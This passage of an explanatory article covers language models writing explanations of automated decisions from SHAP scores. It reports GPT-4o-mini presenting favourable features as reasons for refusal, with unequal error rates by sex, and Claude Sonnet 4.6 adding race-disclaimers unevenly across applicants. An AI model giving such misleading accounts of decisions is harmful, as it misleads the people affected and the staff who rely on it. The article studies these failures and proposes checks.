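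In 86% of these errors, the text presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal, a type of statement the researchers call a plausible falsehood. In one dataset, having one to five years' work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had this much experience, GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of the women and 70% of the men.

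Hiding people's sex from the language model would not prevent this, because the error comes from the experience figure. The two most faithful models showed no such differences between groups, but they could still treat groups unequally in other ways. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of applicants refused by a law school, its texts for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones included a statement that such characteristics had played no part in the decision. The texts were limited to 250 words, and those with the statement mentioned fewer of the applicant's other details.

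A separate check can catch explanations that reverse the direction of a feature's effect. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the text, compares them with the SHAP scores, and sends corrections to the writing model. The system in *Who Are You Explaining To?* uses a second language model to review each text. In one case, the reviewer rejected an explanation for a patient that listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a predicted stroke, although high blood pressure had lowered the stroke model's score. But the reviewer could make the same kind of mistake as the writer, since both are language models.

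That system produces separate texts for clinicians, patients and data scientists from the same SHAP values. It deliberately leaves the measurements out of the patient's version, so a patient could not notice if the model had used the wrong blood pressure. The patient texts were simpler than the others but still took about 12 years of schooling to understand, according to a standard readability formula. Language models acting as judges preferred the system's texts for clinicians and patients, but preferred the text from a single prompt for data scientists. The survey of human readers had only five people in each group.

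Rewording can't resolve the conflict over apologies in the hospital case, because an explanation of one selected complaint doesn't contain the information the debugger needs. The TAXAL framework, presented in *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. A designer first identifies the reader, then decides how much the explanation has to support understanding, practical use and faithful tracing of causes, and then picks a method. Different readers can therefore get different evidence as well as different wording.

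In the TAXAL example, a language model flags a possible heart attack. The cardiologist sees the relevant test results and how the diagnosis would change without one of them, while the patient gets a short statement in plain language. But the researchers made up the example without real doctors or patients, and they used their own judgement to rate how well each method suits each purpose. TAXAL is a useful checklist for designers, but there is no evidence yet that following it leads to better decisions.

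The hospital's safest choice is to show nurses the original sentence from the complaint, which needs no rewording. A language model could help write the letter telling a patient why a complaint had to wait, if a program checks the direction of every reason and a staff member reads the letter before it goes out. The hospital should also compare error rates between groups of patients, since a small overall rate can hide a much larger one for people whose circumstances the model tends to misread.
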